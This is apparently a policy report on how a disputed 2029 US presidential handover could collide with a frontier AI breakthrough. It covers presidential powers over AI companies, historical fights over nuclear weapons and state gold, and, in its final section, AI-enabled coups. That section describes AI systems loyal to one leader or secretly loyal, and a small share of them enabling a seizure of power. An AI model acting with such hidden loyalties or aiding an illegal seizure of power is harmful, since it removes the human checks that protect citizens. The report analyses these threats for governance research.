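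If no candidate has a majority of the electors, the House of Representatives chooses the president, with one vote for each state and 26 needed to win. The Senate separately chooses the vice president. If the House has not chosen a president by noon on January 20, the vice president-elect acts as president. If there is no vice president-elect either, the Speaker of the House acts as president after resigning from Congress. The president pro tempore of the Senate, usually the majority party's longest-serving senator, is next in line, followed by the members of the cabinet, starting with the secretary of state.

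The Speaker is in that order, but the office could be vacant. The House had no Speaker for 22 days in October 2023, and a new House has to elect one in January 2029. A Speaker might also hesitate to give up a seat in Congress for a job that could end the next day, because an acting president in this position must leave as soon as a president or vice president qualifies by being validly chosen and taking the oath.

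### What each candidate gets if neither concedes

The Presidential Transition Act provides an incoming team with offices, money and access to federal agencies. The General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings, administers this support. In 2020 its head waited until 23 November, 20 days after the election, to recognise Joe Biden as the apparent winner, so Biden's team could not begin formal work in the agencies before then.

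Under a 2022 change in the law, the General Services Administration (GSA) no longer has to identify a winner before transition support can begin, as GSA's *Our role in presidential transitions* explains. If one major candidate concedes, the other is entitled to support at once. In the first five days after the election, a concession is the only way to get that support, according to the National Task Force on Election Crises (2024). If neither candidate has conceded by then, both receive equal access for as long as the outcome is reasonably in doubt, according to a summary from the Office of Senator Collins. Bloomberg Government's *How a Post-Jan. 6 Law Maps Out the Presidential Transition* (2024) raised the prospect of "dueling transition teams".

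On 12 December 2028, two transition teams could be inside the Commerce Department and the Pentagon, asking officials the same questions about the California company. Neither team could give orders to those officials or the company. The teams might not learn of the milestone, because the outgoing president controls access to classified information and the transition law gives candidates no right to inspect a private laboratory.

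Agencies must also make succession plans for departing senior political appointees and prepare career officials to fill those posts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Transitions*. The first official to contact an AI company on the afternoon of 20 January could therefore be a civil servant neither candidate chose.

### What a president can do to an AI company

| Power | Legal basis | What it allows | Main limit |
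|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory orders | Defense Production Act of 1950 | Put government orders first, allocate scarce resources, demand information | Most of it expires unless Congress renews it |
| Export controls | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Require a licence before chips, software or technology go abroad or to foreign staff | Does not cover Americans' use of a model at home |
| Procurement | Procurement statutes and the contracts themselves | Cancel contracts, exclude a supplier from defence work | Reaches government purchases and, at most, those of its contractors |
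| Classification | Executive Order 13526, with a few statutes | Restrict access to work done for the government | Leaves out most private research |
| Emergency economic powers | International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 | Block dealings in which foreigners have an interest | Needs a declared emergency that comes largely from abroad |

The Defense Production Act has the widest reach. The Conference Board, a business research group, describes it as a Korean War law that gives the president broad authority to direct companies for national defence. A president can make a company accept a government order and fill it before other customers' orders. Requiring a data centre's owner to give military AI work priority on its chips would be a fairly ordinary use of the law.

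A government demand for a company's model weights would be unusual. The original Defense Production Act included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it lapse in the 1950s. A clause in the military draft law still allows the government to take over plants that refuse certain military orders, though nobody seems to have used it on software. A demand for a version of the model without its safeguards would also meet resistance. Commerce Department rules let a company reject a priority order for something it does not supply, and an AI company could say it supplies no such model.

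Both recent administrations have looked to the Defense Production Act for leverage over AI. The Biden administration used it to make companies report their safety tests, as *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) describes. The act came up again in February 2026 in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) covers.

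The Defense Production Act may not be in force in January 2029. It lapsed in the autumn of 2025, and the law firm Haynes Boone advised that agencies could not issue new priority contracts during the lapse, though they could arguably still place priority orders under some existing ones. An extension then ran to 30 September 2026, according to Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* describes a House bill that would add five years, extending the powers well past the next handover. The published version of the bill (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would also stop a president from controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market for more than a year, with one extension of up to 180 days.

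Money was still flowing under the act three weeks after the September deadline, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). That is weak evidence about whether the power to give orders was still in force, since a lapse does not stop payments on earlier commitments.

Export controls are probably the fastest tool. The Commerce Department can require a single company to get an export licence by sending it a letter, as it did with Nvidia for one of its AI chips in April 2025. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign engineer in California counts as an export, so a broad order could shut many of a laboratory's researchers out of their work. Congress also exempted most export control decisions from the usual form of judicial review, which makes them hard to challenge quickly.

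Classification gives the government only limited control over private AI models. The executive order on classification covers information that the government owns or controls, or that someone produced for it. A company's model weights can't be classified just because they are dangerous, though a government research contract could bring later work under the order. Nuclear weapons design information is an exception, because the Atomic Energy Act restricts it even if a private person or a privately owned model produced it.

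The president's powers under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act depend on a foreign connection. A president could use them to block a foreign investor, or to stop a company from renting computing power to customers abroad. They are poorly suited to directing an American company that trains a model on American chips for American users. The act also exempts information and informational materials, which helped TikTok win a court order in September 2020 against the first Trump administration's restrictions. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the act does not authorise tariffs, another sign that judges will not read it as a general power over the economy.

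A president who wanted to halt the California company's research would have to improvise, perhaps by allocating its chips to other work or keeping its foreign staff away from the model. Either order might slow the research a good deal, but it would invite a lawsuit arguing that the president had used the statute for a purpose Congress never approved.

### The officials who would give the orders

No single agency is in charge of frontier AI. The newest body is the Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump announced on 4 October 2026. Its name came from an order a few days earlier that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government usage (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The new term refers to AI in general, not only to systems that surpass humans. The president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies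 to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, 2026).

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force and has taken over the White House's AI portfolio, according to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Accounts of the other posts differ slightly. *Trump creates 'Super Intelligence Force' to coordinate US AI strategy* (The American Bazaar, 2026) names Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael and Scott Kupor, the government's personnel chief, as co-leaders. *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (Newsday, 2026) lists the three as members who, with Clayton, report to the president and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) adds the vice president, the defence and Treasury secretaries and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser.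 The force has 120 days, until around the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the government's responsibilities.

The force coordinates agencies that have their own legal powers. Because it is based on a presidential announcement, the next president could abolish it on their first day in office.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, is responsible for government testing of AI models. Its director, Chris Fall, left in July 2026 after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Arvind Raman, who runs the federal standards institute, became acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The centre is part of the Commerce Department, which also issues export licences and administers many priority orders under the Defense Production Act. In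 a disputed handover, the commerce secretary may therefore matter more to an AI company than the intelligence director who chairs the task force.

AI companies could keep following their own safety commitments while the presidency was disputed. Just before the force began, executives including Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Greg Brockman and Dario Amodei signed a voluntary accord at the White House with four layers of safety controls. The American Bazaar quoted Trump calling it "self-policing and morally binding", and nobody can enforce it in court.

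### If the dispute ends before 20 January

Suppose both disputed states certify on 13 December, the courts finish by 18 December, and Congress declares a winner on 6 January. On 14 December, while the result is still in doubt, the outgoing president has the Commerce Department send the California company two orders. One gives the Pentagon priority use of half the company's computing power, and the other requires a licence before any foreign employee works on the new model.

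Under American law, a president keeps the full powers of the office until the term ends, so both orders are binding immediately if the statutes cover them. A candidate's promise to cancel them on 20 January does not excuse ignoring them in December.

The company could challenge the orders, as could anyone they directly harm, such as a customer who loses access to computing power. The challengers would normally sue the commerce secretary, because the main statute on reviewing government decisions does not cover the president's own acts. Their best precedent is from 1952. Harry Truman told the commerce secretary to seize the country's steel mills on 8 April, a trial judge ruled against the seizure on 29 April, and the Supreme Court did the same on 2 June. On that timetable, orders given on 14 December would get a first ruling on 4 January and a final one on 7 February, 18 days after the president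 who gave them left office.

The orders would not expire when the outgoing president's term ended. The new president could revoke them on the first day, but that might not undo their effects. If the company has already copied the weights to a government network, or sent them abroad under a licence, a later order cannot reliably get every copy back.

### If nobody has qualified by noon

A 269–269 electoral vote tie would send the choice to Congress. If the state delegations in the House split 25 to 25 and the Senate could not agree on a vice president, the Speaker would resign from Congress at noon on 20 January, take the oath and become acting president.

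An acting president's orders to an AI company are as binding as an elected president's, because the succession statute gives the acting president all the powers of the office. An acting president who expects to serve for a week could therefore approve an irreversible transfer of model weights.

The company could dispute the content of an order in the usual way. It could also argue that the Speaker has no right to give orders as acting president. The secretary of state, who would be next in line among executive officials, could make the same argument. Some constitutional scholars have long argued that only an "officer" can act as president and that members of Congress are not officers. No court has settled the question, because no Speaker has ever served as acting president.

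Congress would largely decide how long an acting presidency lasted. In 1801 the House took 36 ballots over six days to choose Thomas Jefferson. A lawsuit over the underlying vote could take far longer, since the fast timetable for election cases applies only until the electors meet. After the 2008 Senate election in Minnesota, which had no comparable deadline, the courts did not settle the winner until 30 June 2009, 238 days after the vote. An acting presidency of that length would cover about two-thirds of a one-year AI takeoff.

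### If two people issue orders about the same model

Now suppose Congress upholds an objection, discards one state's votes and declares candidate A the winner. Candidate B says the state had lawfully certified its electors and Congress had no right to reject their votes. Both take the oath on 20 January, and each names an acting commerce secretary. At one o'clock A's secretary orders the company to give the Pentagon access to the new model, and an hour later B's secretary forbids the company to give anyone access.

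Only one of them can be president, so at most one of their orders is binding. A starts with the stronger legal position, because the announcement at the joint session counts by statute as a sufficient declaration of who won. B would need a judge to overturn the count. The judge might agree that Congress broke its own rules, or might refuse to decide, on the ground that the Constitution leaves the counting of votes to Congress. A refusal would leave A in office in practice.

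The company could ask a federal court to decide which order it must follow and to suspend any penalties in the meantime. The court might rule on narrower grounds, for instance that neither order falls within the statute. Someone's right to an office can also be challenged through an old type of lawsuit called *quo warranto*. In Washington the attorney general or the local US attorney usually brings it, so those officials would first have to decide which claimant to recognize as president.

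American courts have handled smaller versions of this problem. In November 2017 Leandra English and Mick Mulvaney both claimed to be acting director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, and both wrote to the staff in that role. English sued on a Sunday and lost the first ruling that Tuesday. The judge ruled against her again, in a fuller decision, on 10 January, more than six weeks later. In January 1947 Herman Talmadge and Melvin Thompson each claimed the governorship of Georgia after the governor-elect died before taking office. The state supreme court ruled for Thompson 63 days after the legislature had elected Talmadge.

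| Dispute | What the courts did | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer bureau, 2017 | Refused English an emergency order | 2 days from the lawsuit |
| TikTok, 2020 | Temporarily blocked part of the restrictions | 9 days from the lawsuit |
| Steel seizure, 1952 | First ruling against the government | 21 days from the order |
| Florida, 2000 | Ended the recount | 35 days from the election |
| Steel seizure, 1952 | Final ruling | 55 days from the order |
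| Georgia governor, 1947 | Chose between the claimants | 63 days from the legislature's vote |

Judging by the consumer bureau case, a company could reasonably hope for a temporary ruling within days but might wait two months for a final one. The case is an imperfect guide because English never disputed who was president. If rival presidents each had some support among judges, officials and the armed forces, even a quick ruling might not end the dispute.

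A company that obeys the wrong person has some legal protection. Under section 4557 of the Defense Production Act, someone who complies with an order is not liable for damages or penalties if a court later finds the order invalid. The Congressional Research Service lists that section among the few parts of the act that do not expire. The emergency economic powers similarly protect people who act in good faith. Both protections assume an order under the statute, so it is doubtful that either covers an order on behalf of someone who was never president.

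Under the de facto officer doctrine, courts often uphold the acts of an official who held an office openly and seemed entitled to it, even if the appointment later proves defective, because the public had to rely on someone. This would favour whichever claimant occupied the White House and ran the departments, although doing so would not by itself make that person president.

The penalties for disobedience also differ widely. A wilful breach of a priority order can bring a fine of up to $10,000 and a year in prison, while a wilful export violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and 20 years. Company lawyers might therefore take an export order of doubtful legality more seriously than a legally sound priority order.

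### What a caretaker government would change

In Britain, the prime minister stays in office until the King appoints another, usually within a day of a clear election result. If no party wins a majority, the incumbent keeps full legal powers but acts as a caretaker. By convention, ministers put off major or lasting decisions. If a decision cannot wait, they look for a temporary arrangement or consult the opposition.

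After the election of May 2010, Britain waited five days for a new government. That Sunday, European finance ministers met to agree an emergency fund during the debt crisis. Alistair Darling, still chancellor, attended after speaking to George Osborne and Vince Cable, the finance spokesmen of the two parties that would soon form the next government. Britain had one minister with authority to act, and the parties likely to take over knew what was happening.

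If Google DeepMind reached an AI milestone in London during such a gap, officials would expect the prime minister to consult the other party leaders before making a lasting decision about it. An outgoing American president could voluntarily consult the two transition teams in the same way. But no court would enforce the British convention, so DeepMind would still have to comply with a lawful order from a caretaker who had consulted nobody.

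## What past crises show about control of weapons and state assets

A court can decide whose order is lawful, but someone has to carry out that order. No country has had a leadership dispute in which both sides wanted the same frontier AI system, but several have had one with nuclear weapons or large sums of public money at stake. Historians and courts have established much about who held those assets, who claimed the right to direct them, and what settled the matter.

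*Nuclear Weapons Security Crises* (Sokolski and Tertrais, 2013) collects studies of France, China, the Soviet Union and Pakistan, four states where political turmoil affected the nuclear arsenal. Sokolski and Tertrais count nine states that had built nuclear weapons, so this had happened in nearly half of them.

### The French test of April 1961

On the night of 21 April 1961, four French generals seized Algiers to stop President Charles de Gaulle from letting Algeria become independent. At Reggan, a testing ground in the Sahara, a military and civilian team was preparing France's fourth nuclear test. De Gaulle's government ordered General Jean Thiry, who commanded the team and had the device, to test it as soon as possible. Maurice Challe, the leader of the revolt and a fellow air force general, telephoned Thiry and asked him to keep the bomb because it would "always be useful".

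Thiry gave a vague answer and hesitated for about a day. The army's commander for the Sahara joined the revolt and pressed for a delay, and some of the troops at Reggan openly sympathised with the generals. Thiry then set the test for dawn on 25 April. A heavily guarded convoy drove towards the test tower with nothing on board, while an engineer took the nuclear part of the device there in a Citroën 2CV. The device exploded at 6:05, about four hours after the generals in Algiers had given up.

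Tertrais, who wrote the French chapter, used participants' testimony and a document from the atomic energy commission to conclude that de Gaulle hurried the nuclear test, mainly to show who was in charge. The test had been postponed to 1 May because the device was not ready, and when it was carried out early it yielded about one kiloton, where the engineers had expected at least six. If de Gaulle had feared losing the bomb, he would have ordered its immediate destruction, but Thiry's team waited for a dawn with a better wind forecast. Tertrais's account falls between a popular version, in which France blew up the bomb to keep it from the rebels, and the view of the terrorism researcher Brian Jenkins, who came to believe that nothing of the kind had happened.

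Tertrais concludes that the device was never really at risk. The rebels needed their few reliable regiments on the coast. They would also have had to build a new mechanism to assemble and fire the device, because the existing one was in the test tower. They could still have announced that they had the bomb. In the same volume, Pauly and Sagan are less reassured, because the outcome depended on one general, who seriously considered the rebels' request.

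### China's nuclear sites in the Cultural Revolution

From 1966, Mao Zedong's Cultural Revolution set factions in China's Communist Party, factories and army against each other, and each claimed to be acting for Mao. In September 1966, the engineers at the centre of China's weapons work, the 221 Factory in Qinghai province, split into two camps.

In January 1967, during the Cultural Revolution, a radical group led by Mao's nephew tried to occupy nuclear facilities, but Nie Rongzhen, the head of the weapons programme, had the group intercepted. In February Wang Enmao, the military commander in Xinjiang, threatened to seize the Lop Nur test base unless Mao restrained the Red Guards, the movement's young militants. (The source book also dates this threat to December 1966 in another chapter.) On 23 February troops killed 169 civilians while retaking a newspaper building in Qinghai's capital.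 On 5 March Premier Zhou Enlai imposed martial law on the province and sent the army to run its nuclear weapons factory. By June work was calm enough for China to test its first hydrogen bomb.

Most of the army still obeyed Mao and Zhou, and this decided who controlled China's nuclear weapons. Stokes, who wrote the chapter on China, had little evidence to go on and found no sign that any faction got hold of a warhead. A separate unit called 22 Base kept the warheads, and the missile troops had no peacetime control over them, so a faction would have needed both 22 Base and the missile troops. The most dangerous moment may have been a test in October 1966, when the missile force fired a live nuclear warhead over populated areas. Some people thought the force had acted without permission, but Nie later called the test "a somewhat risky assignment", which sounds more like a decision made under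 pressure than a rogue launch.

### The Soviet briefcases, August 1991

On 18 August 1991 senior Soviet officials tried to remove President Mikhail Gorbachev, who was on holiday at Foros in Crimea. Three people each had a briefcase with a terminal for authorising nuclear strikes: Gorbachev, the defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, and the chief of the general staff, Mikhail Moiseev. Yazov was one of the plotters. Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that Moiseev also supported the plot, then printed a correction because nobody had established that he did.

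Tsypkin (2004), in *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"*, translated testimony from the officers who looked after Gorbachev's nuclear terminal. The plotters cut off Gorbachev, the commander-in-chief, without breaking any codes. At 16:32 the officers' equipment showed that every line was dead. The officers were supposed to obey only the president, but they worked a hundred metres from his house, and the KGB, the security service whose chairman had joined the plot, controlled the doors and the telephones. Their commander in Moscow heard that a rockslide had broken the cable. The next day the general staff ordered the officers to Moscow, and they erased the terminal's memory and took it with them.

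Experts disagree about the other two briefcases. Tsypkin writes that operators in Moscow deactivated them, and that the heads of the rocket forces, navy and air force agreed to keep the plotters from giving orders to the strategic forces. Sokov, who wrote the Soviet chapter, thinks instead that once Gorbachev's terminal went offline, the other two could be used to raise the alert level and, if the warning system registered an attack, to order retaliation.

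Sokov's best evidence comes from two servicemen. One recalled crews near Khabarovsk loading nuclear weapons onto aircraft on the morning of 19 August, and the other described the Northern Fleet's missile submarines going on alert. Their accounts suggest that an order came from the top, but the defence ministry could have sent it through ordinary channels, without a nuclear briefcase. Both writers agree that the general staff could have retaliated without Gorbachev.

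The coup collapsed on 21 August, about 73 hours after Gorbachev lost contact, because the plotters could not take control of Moscow. Nobody has produced evidence that they planned a launch. The danger was that a false alarm could occur during those three days, when the wrong people would have decided how to respond. Outsiders could not tell how serious that danger was. The Los Angeles Times' *Bush, Soviet Official Offer Reassurances on A-Arms* (1991) reported that the Soviet foreign minister insisted the missile forces had stayed under proper control. Documents from the National Security Archive (2021) show that Senator Sam Nunn asked Gorbachev about this in person on 2 September and left unconvinced.

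When the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, thousands of warheads were on Ukrainian soil, while Moscow kept the power to launch them. Sokov estimates that for at least six months, the officers in charge of the weapons could choose whom to serve. Feaver, another contributor, points to pay as a practical factor in their choice, because Ukraine was better able to pay them even though Russia had the stronger claim to command them.

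### American nuclear command, January 2021

The crowd that stormed the Capitol on 6 January 2021 came within about 100 feet of Vice President Mike Pence, whose military aide was carrying a backup nuclear briefcase. A thief could not have launched anything with it, because officers check the identity of anyone who gives a launch order. The Pentagon's inspector general later reviewed whether officials would have known quickly if a briefcase had gone missing.

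Two days after the riot, the Speaker of the House, Nancy Pelosi, asked General Mark Milley, the country's top military officer, what would prevent an unstable president from ordering a nuclear strike. Milley then went over the launch procedure with senior staff. In September he told senators that he knew he was not in the chain of command, but that the rules made him part of the chain of communication.

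Trump's legal authority over nuclear weapons was never in doubt before noon on 20 January. Pelosi feared that he would order a disastrous strike, while Milley's critics feared that Milley would obstruct a lawful order. Neither happened, and no evidence has emerged that Trump considered a strike. On the morning of the inauguration, Trump flew to Florida with one nuclear briefcase while another waited in Washington for Joe Biden. At noon Trump's codes stopped working and Biden's became valid, so the transfer did not require Trump's cooperation. If two people had taken the oath that day, the officers who manage the codes would have had to choose between them.

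### Two presidents and one central bank

Two men took the presidential oath in Côte d'Ivoire on 4 December 2010. The electoral commission had declared Alassane Ouattara the winner of the 28 November run-off, but the Constitutional Council cancelled votes in several northern districts and awarded victory to the incumbent, Laurent Gbagbo. Gbagbo controlled the palace, the ministries and most of the army, while Ouattara was based in a hotel guarded by United Nations troops and was recognised by most foreign governments.

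Gbagbo kept access to the treasury's accounts at first. Côte d'Ivoire shares a currency and a central bank with seven other West African countries, and on 23 December their finance ministers told the bank to accept only the signatures of Ouattara's appointees. The bank's governor, an Ivorian close to Gbagbo, kept releasing money to Gbagbo's government until the region's leaders forced him out on 22 January.

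Gbagbo then seized the bank's branches in the country. That gave him the buildings and whatever cash was in the vaults, but the bank cut the branches off from its payment system, and in February most of the large commercial banks closed. He still found enough money to pay many soldiers and civil servants. The dispute was finally settled by force on 11 April, 109 days after the finance ministers' decision, when Ouattara's fighters captured Gbagbo with support from French and UN helicopters. About 3,000 people died in the crisis.

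### Venezuela's gold in London

The Bank of England holds about 31 tonnes of gold for Venezuela's central bank, and it refused to release any of it well before a second person claimed Venezuela's presidency. Central Banking's *Bank of England kept gold reserves from Venezuelan government, reports say* cited news reports that the Bank refused after a request from the American authorities. The Bank declined to comment.

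In January 2019 Juan Guaidó, the head of Venezuela's opposition-led National Assembly, declared himself interim president, arguing that Nicolás Maduro's re-election was invalid. Britain recognised Guaidó 12 days later. The two men then backed rival boards for the central bank, and both boards claimed the right to give instructions about Venezuela's gold at the Bank of England.

The English courts asked whom the British government recognised as Venezuela's president, not who actually governed the country, because judges have to follow the government's formal statements on recognition. But they disagreed about what the statement meant. The High Court ruled against Maduro's side in 2020, the Court of Appeal overturned that ruling, and the Supreme Court reversed the Court of Appeal in 2021, according to City AM's *Future of Bank of England’s Venezuelan gold back in spotlight*. The Court of Appeal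 had thought Britain might regard Guaidó as the rightful president while still dealing with Maduro as the one in power.

Guaidó never got the gold either, and the opposition ended his interim presidency in January 2023. Three years later American forces captured Maduro, and Vice President Delcy Rodríguez took over. The United States restored diplomatic relations in March 2026, according to *Aftermath of US intervention* by the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA). Yvette Cooper, then Britain's foreign secretary, said that Britain still did not recognise the Venezuelan government and that the Bank of England had to make its own decision about the gold, KQ2 reported.

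In August an opposition deputy described a plan to release Venezuela's gold at the Bank of England through accounts at the US Treasury to pay for rebuilding after an earthquake, according to IntelliNews' *Venezuela's Bank of England gold to be routed through US Treasury accounts* (2026). Rojas (2026) reported in *Alto funcionario británico vendrá por asunto del oro* that a court decision still kept Venezuela from the gold at the end of November. Venezuela was harmed because it went through a pandemic and an earthquake without money that belonged to it, even though nobody came close to stealing the gold.

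### Custodians, outsiders and time

| Dispute | Who had the asset | What someone seizing it would still have needed | How long the doubt lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, 1961 | Thiry's test team | A new way to assemble and fire the device | 3 days |
| China, 1966–67 | Factory staff and the warhead unit | Missiles or aircraft from another force | About 6 months |
| Soviet Union, 1991 | Briefcase officers, general staff, service commanders | Commanders willing to pass on an order | 3 days |
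| Côte d'Ivoire, 2010–11 | Regional central bank | Access to the payment system | 4 months |
| Venezuela, from 2019 | Bank of England | A favourable ruling in London | Almost 8 years so far |

Professionals who handled the weapons every day did much to keep them out of the wrong hands. Training and a sense of duty may have motivated them, but so did caution about their own futures. Thiry may have been waiting to see who would win. Tsypkin thinks the Soviet commanders feared the revenge of Gorbachev or of Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president who was resisting the coup. Both coups looked shaky from the start, so these cases offer little evidence of how custodians would treat a claimant who seemed likely to succeed.

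Foreign recognition made almost no difference in the nuclear crises, which ended too soon or stayed too secret for it to matter. It mattered a great deal in disputes over money, because foreigners held the funds. Even then, it did much more to keep an asset from one claimant than to deliver it to the other. It was also slow compared with a coup. Britain took 12 days to recognise Guaidó, and the West African ministers took 19 to act on the two oaths.

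The nature of the asset usually gave people time to think. Nobody could have used the French device as a weapon that week, and gold in a vault has no effect until someone moves it.

### How far the comparison fits AI

A claimant who wants a frontier system must also persuade, replace or coerce the staff who run it. Access may have symbolic value too. De Gaulle used a nuclear test to show that he was still president, and a claimant to a disputed presidency might demand access to the best model for the same reason, even if they had no use for it.

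The biggest difference between AI models and the weapons and assets in these past crises is that models can be copied. Thiry ended any contest over the French device by exploding it, and the officers at Foros made Gorbachev's terminal useless by erasing it. A company that erased its model weights would keep them only from people who had no copy. An employee could copy the weights without removing the original, so the company might not notice for weeks. Two rival presidents could also use the same model at the same time, which is impossible with a warhead or a gold bar.

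Computing power is harder to copy, and the bank cases are a better guide to it. The owner of a data centre can refuse to serve a claimant, much as the West African central bank did. But Côte d'Ivoire's commercial banks all relied on one payment system, whereas AI companies rent or own data centres in many places and use many suppliers, so a claimant turned away by one owner could try another. Having data centres in many places also protects against a sudden takeover, since no group of generals could occupy every large one in a night.

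Foreign governments would have less influence over an American dispute than they had over Gbagbo or Maduro, because the AI companies and much of their computing power are in the United States. Allies could withhold new chips or shut off data centres on their own soil, but machines already installed in Texas or Virginia would keep running.

AI also leaves less time for reflection. A nuclear weapon is almost useless against a rival in the same city, but someone with access to a frontier system could use it within hours to search captured files, plan arrests or break into an opponent's network. Freezing a model would also reduce its value more than freezing gold does. Martinez (2026), in *Venezuela Gold Doubles in Value in London*, put the gold at roughly $4 billion, about twice the value an English court gave it in 2022. A model locked away for four years would be obsolete, and during a takeoff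 it might lose most of its lead within months. A judge who ordered everyone to wait could therefore greatly reduce the model's value.

Nuclear states also had decades to make custody professional, and their early safeguards were poor. In 1960 a committee of the US Congress found some American nuclear weapons in Europe guarded by a single 18-year-old with a carbine, a finding that helped bring in coded locks. Feaver describes the basic tension in nuclear command as wanting weapons always to fire on a proper order and never to fire without one. China gave priority to preventing unauthorized use and kept its warheads apart from its missiles. An AI company could lock up the master copy of its weights in a similar way, but it earns money only while the model is running, so some working copies have to stay within reach of staff and customers.

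### The trouble with famous cases

A list of well-known disputes exaggerates how often control comes into doubt, because these crises became famous for their dramatic events. Sokolski and Tertrais chose their four countries partly because each had been through severe upheaval. Routine transfers of control, such as a central bank accepting a new finance minister's signature, rarely get case studies.

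The list could also make the risk look too small. Nobody has yet lost a usable nuclear weapon to an unauthorised group in a political crisis, but the four nuclear crises described here are too few to show that such a loss is unlikely. If each had carried a one-in-five chance of disaster, there would still have been a 41% chance that all four ended safely.

A near miss is also hard to interpret because disaster came close, which suggests danger, but did not happen, which suggests safety. Pauly and Sagan suggest asking whether a planned safeguard or good luck prevented the disaster, and what people changed afterwards. By that test, the American switch of codes at noon and China's separation of warheads from missiles were well-designed safeguards, although the Chinese army's takeover of the factory was improvised. Thiry's decision and the Soviet commanders' agreement look more like luck. After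 1991 Russia took the president's bodyguards and telephones away from the KGB but, as far as outsiders know, left the command system as it was.

Tertrais has since become more reassuring about nuclear history in general. In *“On the brink”—really?* (2017), he examined 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents and found that the people in charge were nearly always careful and that there were few close calls. Most of those cases were confrontations between states or false alarms, in which the crews knew who their commander was.

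Much of the evidence also comes from people with an interest in how their actions are judged. Sokolski warns that participants may have reasons to embellish or lie about what they intended. The Soviet officers gave their accounts to prosecutors, Milley was answering accusations of overstepping, and the French engineers were recalling their own roles decades later.

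## How a decisive AI advance could change a disputed succession

A president who has lost an election and wants to stay in office needs help from thousands of people. Officers have to pass on orders, officials have to keep paying salaries, and judges have to give way or fail to get their rulings enforced. Most of these people could refuse, and in a settled democracy most probably would. The main fear about advanced AI in a disputed succession is that it could do their work instead, so their refusal would no longer stop the president.

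### Why keeping power takes so many people

Naunihal Singh's 2014 book *Seizing power*, which draws on 471 coup attempts and 300 hours of interviews with participants, argues that a coup is a coordination game rather than a battle won by the stronger side or a rough kind of election won by the more popular one. In a coordination game, each person wants to do what everyone else is doing. Soldiers rarely want to fight their comrades, and nobody wants to be on the losing side, so officers decide mostly based on what they expect other officers to do. *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, in The Strategy Bridge, points out that people on the ground can't easily tell whether a coup is working, and that backing the wrong side is very dangerous.

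A government that every army officer dislikes is safe if each officer believes that the others will defend it, and one that every officer likes could fall without a fight if each believes that the others have abandoned it. This is why plotters have so often seized the main radio station, a tactic that Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* describes. If they confidently claim victory and nobody contradicts them, officers can come to believe that the others have given up, and the claim can come true as a result.

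The same logic would apply at noon on 20 January 2029 if two people had taken the presidential oath. Generals, Treasury officials and police chiefs would each want to know whom the others would obey. A Supreme Court ruling or a result declared in Congress helps them coordinate even if many of them think it is wrong, because they all hear it at the same time and know the others have heard it too.

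However, coup statistics are a poor guide to how often a defeated incumbent could stay in power. Singh's definition, quoted in *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups* (Anderson 2016), covers only explicit action by part of the armed forces, police or security services to overthrow a government. Powell and Thyne (2011) compiled a standard list of coups that leaves out events in which the chief executive remains in office. A president who simply refused to leave would probably fall outside both counts.

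Anderson, a law professor, also warns that game theory has to fit a country's history. A country used to bloodless coups needs a different analysis from one where a coup would be a complete break with legitimacy. The United States is clearly the second kind, and its officers strongly expect their colleagues to obey the law, which protects the country from a coup.

### AI that obeys one leader

In an AI-enabled coup, a small group illegally seizes or keeps power by relying on advanced AI for work that earlier plotters needed many people to do. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) give the fullest account of the danger in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report from the research organisation Forethought. They consider AI far more capable than the systems of 2025, better than top human experts at planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design, and cheap enough to run in millions of copies. They name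 three risk factors: AI that is loyal to an institution's leader, AI with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to powerful capabilities. A loyal system is one trained to put one person's instructions or interests ahead of everyone else's.

Even a dictator depends on soldiers and officials who can refuse, stall or talk to a journalist. A leader who replaced them with loyal AI would escape those checks, and could do it openly. For example, a president might argue that military AI should obey the commander-in-chief and that software in government departments should carry out the elected government's policy. In one of the report's scenarios, the armed forces buy robots that have learned to follow both the law and the head of state but have no clear guidance on which comes first.

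That gap would matter at once in a disputed succession, because each claimant would say the law was on their side. Someone would also have to tell the system who was president after noon on 20 January. The officers who manage the nuclear codes also have to know who is president, but unlike the system, they can be challenged by a colleague or summoned by a judge.

A partly automated army might be enough for a coup. Davidson and colleagues note that 60 soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey in 1967 and only ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana, because other forces did not step in. In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson said that a plotter could succeed with a tenth of the AI systems secretly loyal to them if the rest did nothing during a constitutional crisis. Telling military AI to do nothing when in doubt would therefore help whoever moved first, even though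 the rule sounds cautious.

Among civilian bodies, Davidson and colleagues worry especially about those meant to check the executive, such as electoral commissions. US elections are less exposed than those in many countries because thousands of state and local offices run them and the president doesn't employ their staff. Federal departments are more exposed. If the Justice Department relied on AI to prepare its cases, a president could challenge results in many counties at once, and fewer government lawyers could resign in protest.

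### Hidden loyalties

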